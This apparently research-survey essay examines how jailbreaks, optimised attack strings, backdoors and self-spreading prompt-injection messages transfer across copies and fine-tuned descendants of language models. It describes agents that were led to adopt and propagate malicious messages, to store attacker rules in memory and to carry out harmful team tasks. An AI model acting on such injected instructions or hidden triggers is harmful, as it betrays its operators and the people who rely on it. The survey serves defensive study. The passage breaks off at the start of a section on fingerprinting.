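# How attack transfer decays as copies of one mind diverge through experience

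## Copies, attacks and the ways copies come to differ

A digital mind runs as software, so whoever holds the file can copy it as often as the hardware allows. Copying the mind also copies its weaknesses. Suppose a firm runs a million copies of one mind as bookkeepers, and an attacker finds a message that gets one of them to approve a false invoice. If the copies were still identical and read the message in identical circumstances, it would work about equally well on all of them. But the other 999,999 have spent months on different clients' accounts, and some have had further training, so the message may work on only some of them.

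Nobody can run that test on a population of minds today, but researchers can run a similar test on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They find an attack on one model and then try the attack on other models derived from the first.

### What a copy is

A copy is a mind or model that starts from the same stored state as another. For a language model, that state is mostly a file of weights. These are numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds. In a toy model that guesses whether a film review is favourable, one weight might fix how heavily the word "dull" counts against the film. Two computers that load the same file and receive the same text will compute the same probabilities for what comes next, apart from rounding differences. Hinton (2023) says in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological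 Intelligence?* that digital computation allows exactly the same model to run on different hardware, which makes the model in a sense immortal.

A brain has no such file. Hinton contrasts digital computers with analog hardware that, like the brain, relies on its own physical quirks, so what it has learned is lost when the hardware fails. No present method can read out what a brain has learned. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how laboratories map a brain down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons. They fix the tissue after death, cut it into ultrathin slices and image the slices, which destroys the original. Recording a living brain avoids the destruction but misses most of the detail. No method has yet captured the individual signals of nearly all the neurons in any organism's whole brain.

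Hundreds of scientists took six years to map a fly's brain, which is the size of a poppy seed, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, and researchers expect a map of the mouse brain to take another 10 to 15. Even a complete map is not enough to make a copy. Biologists have the full wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a one-millimetre worm, but still cannot reproduce its brain activity in a computer. Only digital minds, therefore, can be copied exactly, and Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, expect their reproduction to be rapid and cheap.

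### How training makes a language model and changes it

Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the real continuation more probable. After enough pages about France, the model gives "Paris" a high probability following "The capital of France is".

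Context is the text a model is given when it answers, including instructions, the conversation so far and any memories the surrounding software has retrieved. If a user mentions that her dog is called Biscuit, the model can tell her the dog's name ten messages later, although its weights have not changed. It won't have the name in a new conversation unless the software retrieves it from a stored memory.

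Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of data. A publisher that wants a mathematics tutor, for example, might train a model on a few thousand worked solutions. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small extra tables of numbers alongside them, which the publisher can attach or remove. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported that it could cut the number of trainable values by a factor of 10,000 on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. If teachers keep choosing hints over bare answers, the tutor comes to give hints.

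These labels can overlap. "Full" and "low-rank" describe which parameters change, while RLHF describes where the training signal comes from, so a developer can perform RLHF with low-rank adapters. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, count all these methods as fine-tuning because they all update a model's parameters. A fine-tuned model is a descendant of the parent model it started from, and two descendants of one parent are siblings.

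### Jailbreaks, optimised strings and backdoors

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safety training taught it to refuse, and it can be worded in ordinary language. Suppose the publisher has trained its tutor not to give out the answers to a take-home test. A pupil who gets the answers by asking for a bedtime story that includes them has found a small jailbreak.

An optimised string is text found by automated search that forces a chosen response from a particular model. A harmless one might be a run of jumbled characters that makes the tutor open its reply with a limerick. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used version of the search, which looks for the input most likely to make the model begin its reply agreeably. The search uses calculations on the model's weights, so the attacker needs a copy of the model. The resulting string is fitted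 to those exact weights, so it may stop working when they change. An optimised string that gets the model past a refusal is also a jailbreak.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. A backdoored tutor might mark homework fairly but always give full marks to work containing a certain phrase. Li and colleagues list other triggers, such as long text templates, themes and cues that cross from one language to another, and suggest thinking of a trigger as a pattern of conditions. Since the model behaves normally when the pattern is absent, a tester who does not know the trigger can easily miss the backdoor.

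### Three degrees of divergence

Divergence means the differences in memory, weights or both that build up between copies after they are made. It need not be permanent. As Hinton points out, digital copies could study different material and then pool what they have learned by averaging their weight changes. Without such pooling, some copies can diverge much more than others.

Copies differ least when they have **identical weights but different contexts**. The bookkeepers have different client files and different notes from last month, but they all share any weakness that training left in the weights. The attacker's message arrives with different text around it for each copy, which may or may not change the response.

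**Modest weight change through fine-tuning.** Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight openly released models with the chat versions their makers fine-tuned from them. Fine-tuning changed almost every table of weights, including 337 of 339 in Qwen2.5-7B and all 291 in Llama-3.1-8B, but it did not change them much. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated, stayed at about 0.99 or higher in all eight pairs. The average size of the change, relative to the original weights, ranged from 0.6% in Mistral-7B to about 16% in Llama-3.2-1B. Changes of this size accompany the shift from continuing text to following instructions, so two models can have similar weights and still behave quite differently.

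Reinforcement learning seems to change fewer weights than training on example answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that it left between 68.5% and 96% of weights effectively unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for training on example answers. This is compatible with Wang's count, because a single altered weight is enough to make a whole table differ. They also ran the same training twice with different random seeds, and about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, against 37% expected by chance. Siblings that train separately may therefore change in partly the same places, which would leave them more alike than "divergence" suggests.

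The number of weights that count as changed depends heavily on the cut-off. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counted a weight as changed only if it moved by at least a hundredth of the normal spread of the parent's weights. By that standard, essentially no weights changed in either of two reinforcement learning runs. The full fine-tune moved the weights about seven times as far as the low-rank one, but the runs used models of different sizes, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

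**Heavy retraining.** Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math descend from the general Qwen2.5 models but went through a second long round of pretraining on specialised text. Wang found that their cosine similarity to the parent had fallen to between 0.53 and 0.75. A further test suggests that they differ from the parent in kind as well as degree. Wang moved the weights in a descendant's main layers back towards the parent's values in ten stages and measured the prediction error at each. The error hardly rose for four ordinary chat models, and their blends still worked as language models. For the smallest Coder and Math models it rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats, so the blended model gave the correct next word, or piece of a word, roughly a thousandth of its earlier probability and no longer worked as a language model.

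The line between modest and heavy change is less clear than it looks from those numbers. All the heavily retrained models in Wang's comparison came from one family, and Llama-3.2-1B, which had gone through only ordinary chat training, showed a rise of about 2.7 nats in the same test.

**Separately trained models** never shared a stored state, so they are not copies, but they serve as a comparison. Distance in weights is not a useful measure here. In another experiment, Wang shuffled the internal units in part of a small Qwen model without changing its output beyond rounding error, and the cosine similarity between that part and its counterpart in the chat version dropped from about 1 to 0.002. Separately trained models have no common ordering of units, so their weights would look unrelated even if they behaved alike. Researchers can instead compare behaviour by running the same attack on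 these models. If a message fools models with no shared ancestry, its success on two sibling copies is weak evidence that they inherited a flaw.

### Accidental and planted weaknesses

Some of the original's weaknesses are accidental. Pretraining and safety training leave gaps that every copy starts out with, and an attacker may find a jailbreak or an optimised string that exploits them. Someone planted others, such as backdoors, before the original was copied, for instance by adding doctored examples to the training data or by editing the weights directly.

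We have no good reason to expect accidental weaknesses and planted backdoors to fade at the same rate. An accidental weakness may depend on details of the weights that later training happens to disturb. Someone who plants a backdoor can anticipate that training and prepare for it, and Li and colleagues list survival through further fine-tuning, merging and safety repairs among attackers' aims.

How far a backdoor can spread also depends on when an attacker plants it. Li and colleagues separate attacks made before, during and after fine-tuning. A backdoor planted in the parent model before fine-tuning passes to every descendant. One added while a single descendant is being trained stays with that descendant and any later copies of it, so for the million bookkeepers it is mostly a local problem.

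Divergence can also create weaknesses. In tests, Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can damage a chat model's safety behaviour. This shift, which they call safety alignment drift, needs no trigger. A copy that now resists the attacker's original message may have become easier to manipulate in another way, so a failed attack on a diverged copy shows only that the copy resists that attack.

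### Why the evidence comes from language models

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a simple family tree of language models, with a pretrained model at the root and exactly one parent for every later model. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg collected data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, where a tag on a model's page can name its parent. One family, which began with a model from IBM, had 147 members over five generations. Developers sometimes merge two models into one, so a model can have more than one parent. The tags also depend on whoever uploaded the model.

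When the records are missing, statistics can sometimes show whether one model descends from another. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test of whether a model's responses carry traces of the order of a suspected ancestor's training data. The traces remained after 70,000 further training steps, although nobody had tried to preserve them, and the odds of so strong a match arising by chance were about 1 in 10⁶⁵.

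The other advantage is that an experimenter can run the identical attack on parent and descendant, which nobody can do with two people. Tan and colleagues took eight released chat models, all with safety training, and fine-tuned each on five datasets covering general instructions, programming and school mathematics. That gave 40 descendants with known parents. The attacker has the parent's weights but cannot access the descendant, even to query it. An attack counts as transferring only if the same prompt works on both. For comparison, they also tried the attacks built on each parent on the other parents' descendants.

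## How transfer and divergence are measured

To find out how fast attack transfer decays, a researcher needs to measure how well the attack still works on each copy and how far that copy has diverged from the original. There are several ways to measure each, and they can give very different results for the same copy.

### Success, transfer and conditional transfer

Attack success rate is the share of attack inputs that work on a given model. If 30 of an attacker's 100 messages get a bookkeeping copy to approve a false invoice, the attack success rate on that copy is 30%. That figure doesn't show whether the same 30 messages worked on the original.

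The transfer success rate, which Tan and colleagues report, counts only the attacks that work on both the parent model and the descendant, as a share of all the attacks tried. Conditional transfer starts from the attacks that worked on the parent and asks what share of those also work on the descendant:

conditional transfer = transfer success rate ÷ attack success rate on the parent

Suppose that 10 of the 100 messages work on the parent. Nine of those ten also work on a descendant, as do 21 messages that failed on the parent. The descendant's attack success rate is 30%, its transfer success rate is 9% and its conditional transfer is 90%. The 9% understates the risk from an attacker who holds the parent, because that attacker can try all 100 messages on it in private and send only the ten that work, nine of which will also work on the descendant.

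The correction also matters in real data. In Tan and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-13B, strings from a common search method had an average transfer success rate of 9.4%, but the method had succeeded on only 24% of requests on the parent, so conditional transfer was about 39%.

To measure transfer, the researcher has to record the result of each attack on both models, because two separate success rates are not enough. If half the attacks work on the parent and half work on the descendant, the two halves could be the same attacks or have none in common.

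### Retained share

The retained share corrects for attacks that work even on models with no shared ancestry. Let P, D and U be an attack's success rates on the parent, the descendant and unrelated models:

retained share = (D − U) ÷ (P − U)

Suppose a set of attacks works 80% of the time on the parent, 50% on a descendant and 20% on unrelated models. The success rate on the parent is 60 points higher than on unrelated models, and the rate on the descendant is 30 points higher, so the retained share is 30/60, or 0.5. A retained share of 1 means the attacks work as well on the descendant as on the parent, and 0 means they work no better on the descendant than on unrelated models.

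If U rises to 60% and D to 65% while P stays at 80%, the retained share falls to 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. Most of the attack's success on the descendant now has nothing to do with shared ancestry. This copy is still in more danger than the first one, so its operator should worry about D. The operator can use the retained share to judge how much safer an unrelated model would be. Here, it would lower the success rate by only five points.

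U can be high. When Tan and colleagues tried their attack on descendants of a model other than the one it was built on, many success rates were above 60%. Attacks built on Qwen-7B succeeded more often on a DeepSeek descendant than on Qwen's own, which would make the retained share for that pairing negative.

The retained share becomes more sensitive to measurement error as U approaches P. A three-point error in D changes it by 0.05 when the gap between P and U is 60 points, but by 0.6 when the gap is five points. Using poorly defended unrelated models will raise U and make inheritance look weaker than it is.

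### How far a copy has moved

The simplest measure of divergence is the number of training examples or steps since copying. It is easy to record, but a thousand familiar examples may change a model less than a thousand unfamiliar ones. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on the same questions in two separate runs, once with the dataset's answers and once with answers the model had written itself. The model's safety behaviour deteriorated far less when it was trained on its own answers.

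The distance between two models' weights measures the change between them directly. It works reasonably well for a parent and a lightly trained descendant, because their units are still in the same order. But Wang's shuffling experiment showed that two models can behave identically even when their weights look unrelated. Tan and colleagues use this as a defence. Before fine-tuning a parent, they secretly rearrange and rescale its weights in a way that leaves its answers unchanged.

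Another option is to compare the models' outputs using KL divergence, which measures how much less probable the parent's answers are under the descendant than under the parent, on average. If the parent gives "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 10%, and the descendant gives each 50%, the KL divergence is about 0.37 nats; for identical models it is zero. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used it to predict forgetting, the loss of older skills during fine-tuning. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in language models, while the size of the weight changes did not predict forgetting consistently. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52, and some models whose outputs shifted further forgot less. Both papers measured the loss of skills rather than weaknesses, so neither shows that output shift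 would predict how attack transfer decays.

### Comparing representations

A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a model encodes an input, and researchers can write it down as a long list of numbers. The lists from two models are not directly comparable, because the tenth number in one may have no counterpart in the other. The mutual nearest-neighbour measure gets round this by asking whether the two models group inputs in the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculate it as follows:

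1. Give both models the same set of inputs and record each model's representation of every input.
2. Within each model separately, find the k other inputs whose representations are closest to each input's.
3. For each input, count how many of its k neighbours are the same in both models, and divide by k.
4. Average the result over all the inputs.

Take five requests and set k to 1, so that each has a single nearest neighbour. The neighbours here are invented.

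| Request | Nearest in the parent | Nearest in the descendant | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake bread | Bake a cake | Bake a cake | Yes |
| Bake a cake | Bake bread | Bake bread | Yes |
| Mend a bicycle | Mend a car | Mend a car | Yes |
| Mend a car | Mend a bicycle | Write a poem | No |
| Write a poem | Bake a cake | Mend a car | No |

Three of the five match, so the score is 0.6. Two unrelated models would score 0.25 on average by chance, because each request has only four possible neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that the chance score is k ÷ (n − 1) for n inputs. They argue that a similarity score is meaningless without such a baseline, which is also why the retained share includes U. They propose shuffling one model's inputs many times and setting the zero point at a score that the shuffled inputs seldom exceed. Our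 example would fall below that zero point, because shuffling the five requests gives three or more matches about 18% of the time.

Real studies use far more inputs. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, used 10,000 harmless prompts, set k to 100, and took the representations four-fifths of the way through each model's layers. They used harmless prompts so that the score would not depend on how the models refuse. They chose that depth because it predicted transfer best, which may somewhat overstate how well the measure works.

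Scores from different papers are often not comparable. Angell and colleagues divide the number of neighbour links that two models share by the number of distinct links in either, so our example would score 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43, by their method. The score also depends on k. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that it automatically reaches 1 once k is large enough to cover the whole set. In our example this happens at k = 4, when every request has all the others as neighbours in both models.

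### What can go wrong

A person or program has to judge whether each response counts as a successful attack. The crudest judge is a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", which counts any response without one as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that put a request into a less common language. The success rate was 96% when judged by a phrase list, but 2.7% when judged by a language model that checked whether the response gave a specific and convincing answer. Of 50 responses from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. For another attack, a trained classifier found no successes while the language model found a 37% success rate, so we cannot simply trust the strictest judge.

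Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the damage. If a judge catches a share h of real successes and wrongly flags a share f of failures, and the true success rate is a, then on average:

measured rate = h × a + f × (1 − a)

A judge that catches 90% of successes (h) and wrongly flags 30% of failures as successes (f) turns a true success rate of 50% into a measured rate of 60%. This distortion cancels out of the retained share if h and f are the same for the parent, the descendant and the unrelated models, because the judge then shifts and scales all three success rates in the same way.

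Judge error does not cancel if the judge errs differently on the two models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. Suppose the 60% belongs to a parent and the 46% to its descendant, with U correctly measured at 20%. The retained share would then be 0.65, even though no transfer had been lost.

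Repeated attempts can also raise the measured success rate. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1%, that is about 60% after 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 harmful requests with no attack added. None succeeded on a single try, but with 100 tries each, half succeeded by the stricter judge's count and all of them by the phrase list's count.

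Repeated tries can hide decay almost completely. If fine-tuning cuts an attack's success rate from 50% per try to 5%, an attacker who makes 100 tries still has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once on either model. Angell and colleagues therefore sample ten responses to each attack and report both the average score, which they call jailbreak strength, and the highest, which they call jailbreak success. The average is more informative about decay, while the highest is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve.

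Safety alignment drift, the loss of safety behaviour after harmless fine-tuning, can also **raise D without any inheritance**. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found substantial drift after low-rank fine-tuning on school mathematics, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes such drift to disruption of the mechanism that steers a model towards refusal. Many attacks will succeed on such a descendant, including ones that never worked on its parent, so a researcher who looks only at D may mistake the drift for an inherited flaw.

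One check is to send the descendant plain harmful requests. Tan and colleagues did this and found success rates near zero, so their descendants had not simply stopped refusing. Their refusals might still have become easier to overcome with an attack. A better check is to give the unrelated models the same fine-tuning, so that any general weakening raises both U and D. Tan and colleagues' tests on the wrong parents' descendants come close to this, because those descendants had all received the same general-instruction training.

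Even then, one descendant is a small sample. Fraser and colleagues repeated fine-tuning runs that were identical except for the random seed. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. If P were 80% and U were 20%, a nine-point change in D would change the retained share by 0.15.

### Shapes of decay

With retained share on one axis and divergence on the other, the measurements should trace a curve that starts at 1. Three shapes are plausible. Write x for the amount of divergence:

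- **Exponential to zero:** 2^(−x/h), where h is now the half-life. Each equal stretch of training removes the same fraction of what is left, so copies eventually become as different as strangers as far as the attack is concerned.
- **Exponential to a floor:** c + (1 − c) × 2^(−x/h). Part of the advantage fades and a share c never does, however long the copies live apart.
- **Power law:** (1 + x/s)^(−b), where s and b set the scale and steepness. The loss is quick at first and then ever slower. There is no floor, but old copies stay exposed for a very long time.

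The table shows an invented case in which all three curves pass through 50% at 1,000 training steps. The floor is 30%, and the power law has b = 1.

| Training steps since copying | Exponential to zero | Exponential to a floor | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 12.5% | 32% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 30% | 9% |
| 100,000 | effectively 0% | 30% | 1% |

If the message always worked on the original and never works on unrelated minds, then after 10,000 steps each it would still fool about 1,000 of the million bookkeepers under the first curve, 300,000 under the second and 91,000 under the third. At 3,000 steps, the floor and the power law are only seven percentage points apart, which is less than the gap Fraser and colleagues got from changing a random seed, so researchers running a short experiment could easily mistake one for the other.

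An average curve can also hide differences between attacks. If every attack decays exponentially but at its own rate, the average over many attacks can follow a power law. If some attacks never decay, the average will level off above zero. An attacker who can find out which attacks last longest will do better than the average curve suggests.

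## Copies with the same weights and different memories

Most of the million bookkeepers have had no further training, so their weights are still identical and only their contexts differ.

### How context changes a response

The surrounding software puts every message into a prompt format, a fixed layout that might add a sentence describing the assistant and speaker labels. The model uses the formatted message and the rest of its context to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text, adds one piece, and repeats.

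*ProFLingo* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes the chance of a particular response as the product of the chances of its pieces, so small shifts compound. Suppose a bookkeeper's approval of the false invoice takes four pieces of text. If the attack gives each piece a 90% chance, the whole approval has a 66% chance. If another client's notes lower the chance of each piece to 70%, the chance of approval falls to 24%.

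The copies' weights stay the same, so if the two bookkeepers swapped notes, each would respond to the attack as the other had. A copy that loses its notes again responds as the original did. A different context can keep an attack from reaching a weakness, but the weakness remains unless the weights change.

Experience also affects a copy's response only while it is in the context. A copy working as a bookkeeper may have a year of notes, but the software might retrieve only three of them for a given message. If two copies have no notes that match the message, they will see nearly the same text, even if their experiences have been very different.

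### One model in six prompt formats

Jin and colleagues tested how much the prompt's layout alone matters. They chose a wrong target answer for each of 50 common-sense questions (for example, that the sun rises in the north) and optimised strings to force those answers from Llama-2-7B. They then tried the strings on the same unmodified model in six prompt formats. They had optimised strings for two formats at once when using their own method and GCG, an established search method, but for only one format when using a third method, ARCA.

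| Prompt format | ARCA (one format) | GCG (two formats) | Jin and colleagues' method (two formats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 94% | 96% | 98% |
| Custom | 70% | 96% | 96% |
| Tigerbot | 70% | 92% | 98% |
| Dolly V2 | 66% | 90% | 92% |
| Alpaca | 64% | 90% | 98% |
| ChatGPT | 54% | 92% | 92% |

The ARCA strings forced 47 of the 50 answers in their best format and 27 in their worst, so between 24 and 27 strings must have worked in both. That puts conditional transfer, the share of strings working in the best format that also worked in the worst, at 51% to 57%. The same calculation for Jin and colleagues' own strings gives 92% to 94%. On eight unrelated models, the ARCA strings worked 6% of the time on average and Jin and colleagues' strings 2.5%, so correcting for this baseline changes little.

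ARCA differs from the other two methods in how it searches as well as in the number of formats, so this comparison can't show that the second format made the difference. *SRAF* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison because it used the same search method to build strings for one format and for several. Average success on the unmodified Llama-2-7B was 78% with one format and 90% with several.

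How much a copy's context protects it depends on the attack as well as the copy. An attacker who has the original can test attacks in many contexts and keep the ones that work in all of them. But a prompt format is only a few lines of text, and copies with months of separate experience would differ by much more.

### Populations that share one model

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, ran an early test with larger differences. They simulated groups of agents, models run by software that gives them memory and lets them act over many steps. Every agent ran LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images as well as text, but each had its own role, its own album of up to ten images and a record of its last three exchanges. In each round the agents paired off at random, and one agent in each pair showed the other an image and asked about it. The researchers put an attack image in one agent's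 album. It was designed to make any agent holding it produce a preset harmful sentence and show the image to its next partner.

Gu and colleagues compared brief, similar conversations with more varied ones, in which the agents played their roles more fully. In groups of 256 agents, the image had affected about 94% by round 16 when the conversations were similar and 88% to 92% when they were varied. By round 24, it had affected more than 99% in both cases. Extending the agents' memory from three exchanges to fifteen made no consistent difference. In a run with about a million agents, 1,024 of which started with the image, the image affected almost all of them before round 32.

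More varied histories delayed this attack by only a round or two, but they sometimes defeated weaker versions of the image. In one such run, the infection rate rose and then suddenly dropped. The image was still passing from agent to agent, but the agents holding it had stopped producing the set sentence. Gu and colleagues suggest that the chat records accumulating in memory had become too different from those on which the image worked. The scoring probably exaggerated the drop, because it counted only exact matches and many agents still produced something close.

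They also give an equation for the spread. Let c be the share of agents carrying the image, β the chance that a carrier asking a question passes it to a clean partner, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. Then, on average:

change in c per round = β × c × (1 − c) ÷ 2 − γ × c

The equation divides by two because only half the agents ask questions in any round. The share settles at 1 − 2γ/β, where its change is zero. If β is no more than 2γ, the attack dies out.

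This lets us calculate how much partial protection helps. Suppose γ is 10%. If every exposure passes the attack on (β = 100%), 80% of the copies end up carrying it. If differences in memory halve β to 50%, 60% still do. The attack dies out only if β falls to 20%.

Suppose instead that differences in memory make half the copies permanently immune and leave the rest fully exposed. The average chance of infection per exposure is again 50%, but now only 30% of the population ends up carrying the attack, because immune copies resist every exposure, while a copy that escapes once by luck can still be infected later. Operators can also raise γ, the rate at which agents recover, as a later defence called *Cowpox* does.

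Newer agents keep longer memories and interact in more ordinary ways. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated 36 workplace and home settings, each with 3 to 12 people and one assistant per person. All the assistants in a run used the same model, but each had its own profile, private files and background memories. The assistants never messaged one another, so the attack could pass between them only in documents their users exchanged. Each run started with one poisoned document. An assistant that stored the document's message might then write it into later documents.

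| Model | Assistants that adopted the message, groups of 3–12 | Chance of adoption on reading an infected document | Assistants reached, groups of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 69% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 76% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 94% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 90–100% |

The groups of 30 started with three poisoned documents and ran for longer, which helps to explain their higher figures.

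The chance of adoption is the closest measure of a transfer rate in these results. Although the assistants had different jobs and memories, at least 69% of clean assistants that read an infected document became infected, on every model. Limited exposure did more to reduce the attack's spread, since only 18% to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected.

The experiment had no comparison group with blank memories, so we can't tell how many of the failures were due to the readers' memories. The attacker also used an outside server, which a real attacker might not have. Infected assistants sent their new documents to this server, which restored the attack's exact wording. Without it, the message degraded at each step because assistants summarised and paraphrased it.

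All four models went through the same 36 settings, so their assistants started with the same memories. The gap between 38% and 98% must therefore come mainly from the models and from the versions of the attack tuned to each. The spread also varied strongly from one setting to another, but neither the type of setting nor how busy it was explained much of that variation.

Repeated exposure was common. In one of the larger runs, a single document was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. Wiping an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the assistant could have read the document again.

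### Which memories make a difference

In those populations, each agent's whole background differed at once. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) changed the agents' circumstances one at a time in *Mind Viruses*. They had an agent carrying a self-spreading message talk with a clean agent. After each meeting they wiped the conversation but kept the agents' files, so the message survived only if the second agent had saved it. Newly infected agents then met others.

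Giving the clean agents distinct personalities, such as a pirate or a Zen master, did not protect them. The pirate accepted the attacker's instructions in pirate talk. Agents with no defined identity were more susceptible than agents with the default one. Coding tasks reduced the spread, but mainly because infected agents focused on the work and failed to pass the message on. This does not show that a busy agent would resist the message if it received it.

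Where an infected agent saved the message strongly affected whether it spread. In 88% of cases, the agent had saved it in a file that the software loads at the start of every session, and it then infected its next partner 55% of the time. In the other 12%, the agent had saved it elsewhere, and the rate was 17%. Most of the failures in this second group happened because the agent never tried to spread the message, which was still on disk but no longer loaded into its context automatically.

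Surroundings can also weaken an attack. When Papadopoulos and colleagues moved the test to a simulated social network, their search found no message that could keep spreading by persuasion alone. They attribute this partly to the agents' greater distrust of strangers and partly to unrelated posts, which diluted the message.

*Mind Viruses* varied identities and tasks more than stored experience. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested ordinary memories directly by comparing how often a malicious document could plant a false memory in an assistant with harmless memories and in one with none. In one comparison, harmless memories made the attack less successful on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro but more successful on GPT-5.4. In another, they made it more successful on five of the six models, including Sonnet and Kimi. An operator therefore can't count on unrelated experience to make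 a copy safer, and it may make the copy more vulnerable.

Memories relevant to the attacked task can protect an agent better. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes an attack meant to make an agent use the wrong patient's ID. When the researchers first gave GPT-4o-mini correct examples of the same kind of work, the attacker's success rate at planting instructions fell sharply, to 25%. The protection weakened when the software retrieved more memories for each request. The researchers think the extra memories were less relevant and let the malicious one in more easily. A long memory may therefore protect less than a short one with the right examples.

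Relevance can also help the attacker. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tested two agent programs, OpenClaw and Claude Code, on matched business cases that differed only in a cue to the malicious rule's relevance. High relevance raised the share of agents that stored the rule by 30 percentage points on OpenClaw and 25 on Claude Code, and the share that later followed it by 25 and 20 points. On OpenClaw, high relevance turned 36 cases in the attacker's favour and six against. For the bookkeepers, this suggests that a false invoice for printer paper will work best on copies whose clients buy printer paper.

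No arrangement of context is known to be safe in every environment. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* tested 13 ways of organising teams of agents, varying their roles, what each could remember and who could message whom. According to the researchers' summary, the same model could go from refusing a harmful task to carrying it out when only the arrangement changed. The message network that was safest in one environment was the riskiest in another.

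### Copies that remember an attack or have had a warning

The most relevant memory may be of a similar attack. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. An attacker sent one agent a message meant to make the team cause an explosion. Before some runs, the researchers gave every agent a false memory of refusing a different attack, such as a request to send the laboratory's microscope to a particular address.

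Each version ran 180 times, spread evenly over five OpenAI models. The attack succeeded in 42 runs when the agents had no defence, in 30 when they remembered refusing, and in 18 when they remembered refusing and alerting their colleagues. The fall from 42 to 30 could be chance, but the fall to 18 is probably real. General safety instructions did nearly as well as the stronger memory, with 22 or 23 successful attacks.

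How much the false memories protected agents depended on the model. On GPT-4o-mini, the most vulnerable of the five, the attack succeeded in half the runs whether or not the agents remembered refusing. Adding the memory of alerting colleagues cut the success rate to 14%. The false memories had little effect on helpfulness. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), agents with either memory accepted harmless but unusual requests about 87.5% of the time, against 87.1% for agents without one.

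All these memories showed the agent doing the right thing. A real copy that had fallen for an attack might not realize it, and might record the false invoice in its notes as a normal approval.

An explicit warning had a larger effect in *Mind Viruses*. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to the clean agents' instructions, which said that some agents carried self-spreading ideas and told the clean agents not to comply with requests to do something and pass it on. Messages that had previously spread well then almost completely failed to spread. Some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to delete the message from its files.

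The researchers then searched for messages that could get past the warning, using Claude Haiku 4.5. After 15 rounds and more than 150 attempts, none had spread beyond a single agent. This is strong evidence that a warning works when it describes the attack accurately. Every message had to include a request to pass it on, which the warning told agents to look for. A false invoice contains no such request, so the same warning might not help the bookkeepers.

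Copies don't gain this kind of protection just by having separate experiences. If one bookkeeper spots the false invoice and makes a note of it, the note protects only that bookkeeper. The other 999,999 are as exposed as before until someone gives them the note too, which makes their memories more alike.

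## How optimised strings lose effect as training accumulates

Unlike new memories, further training changes a copy's weights, so a string optimised against the original's weights should gradually become less effective on the copy. Much of the evidence on how fast this happens comes from research on catching people who use stolen models.

### Strings as fingerprints

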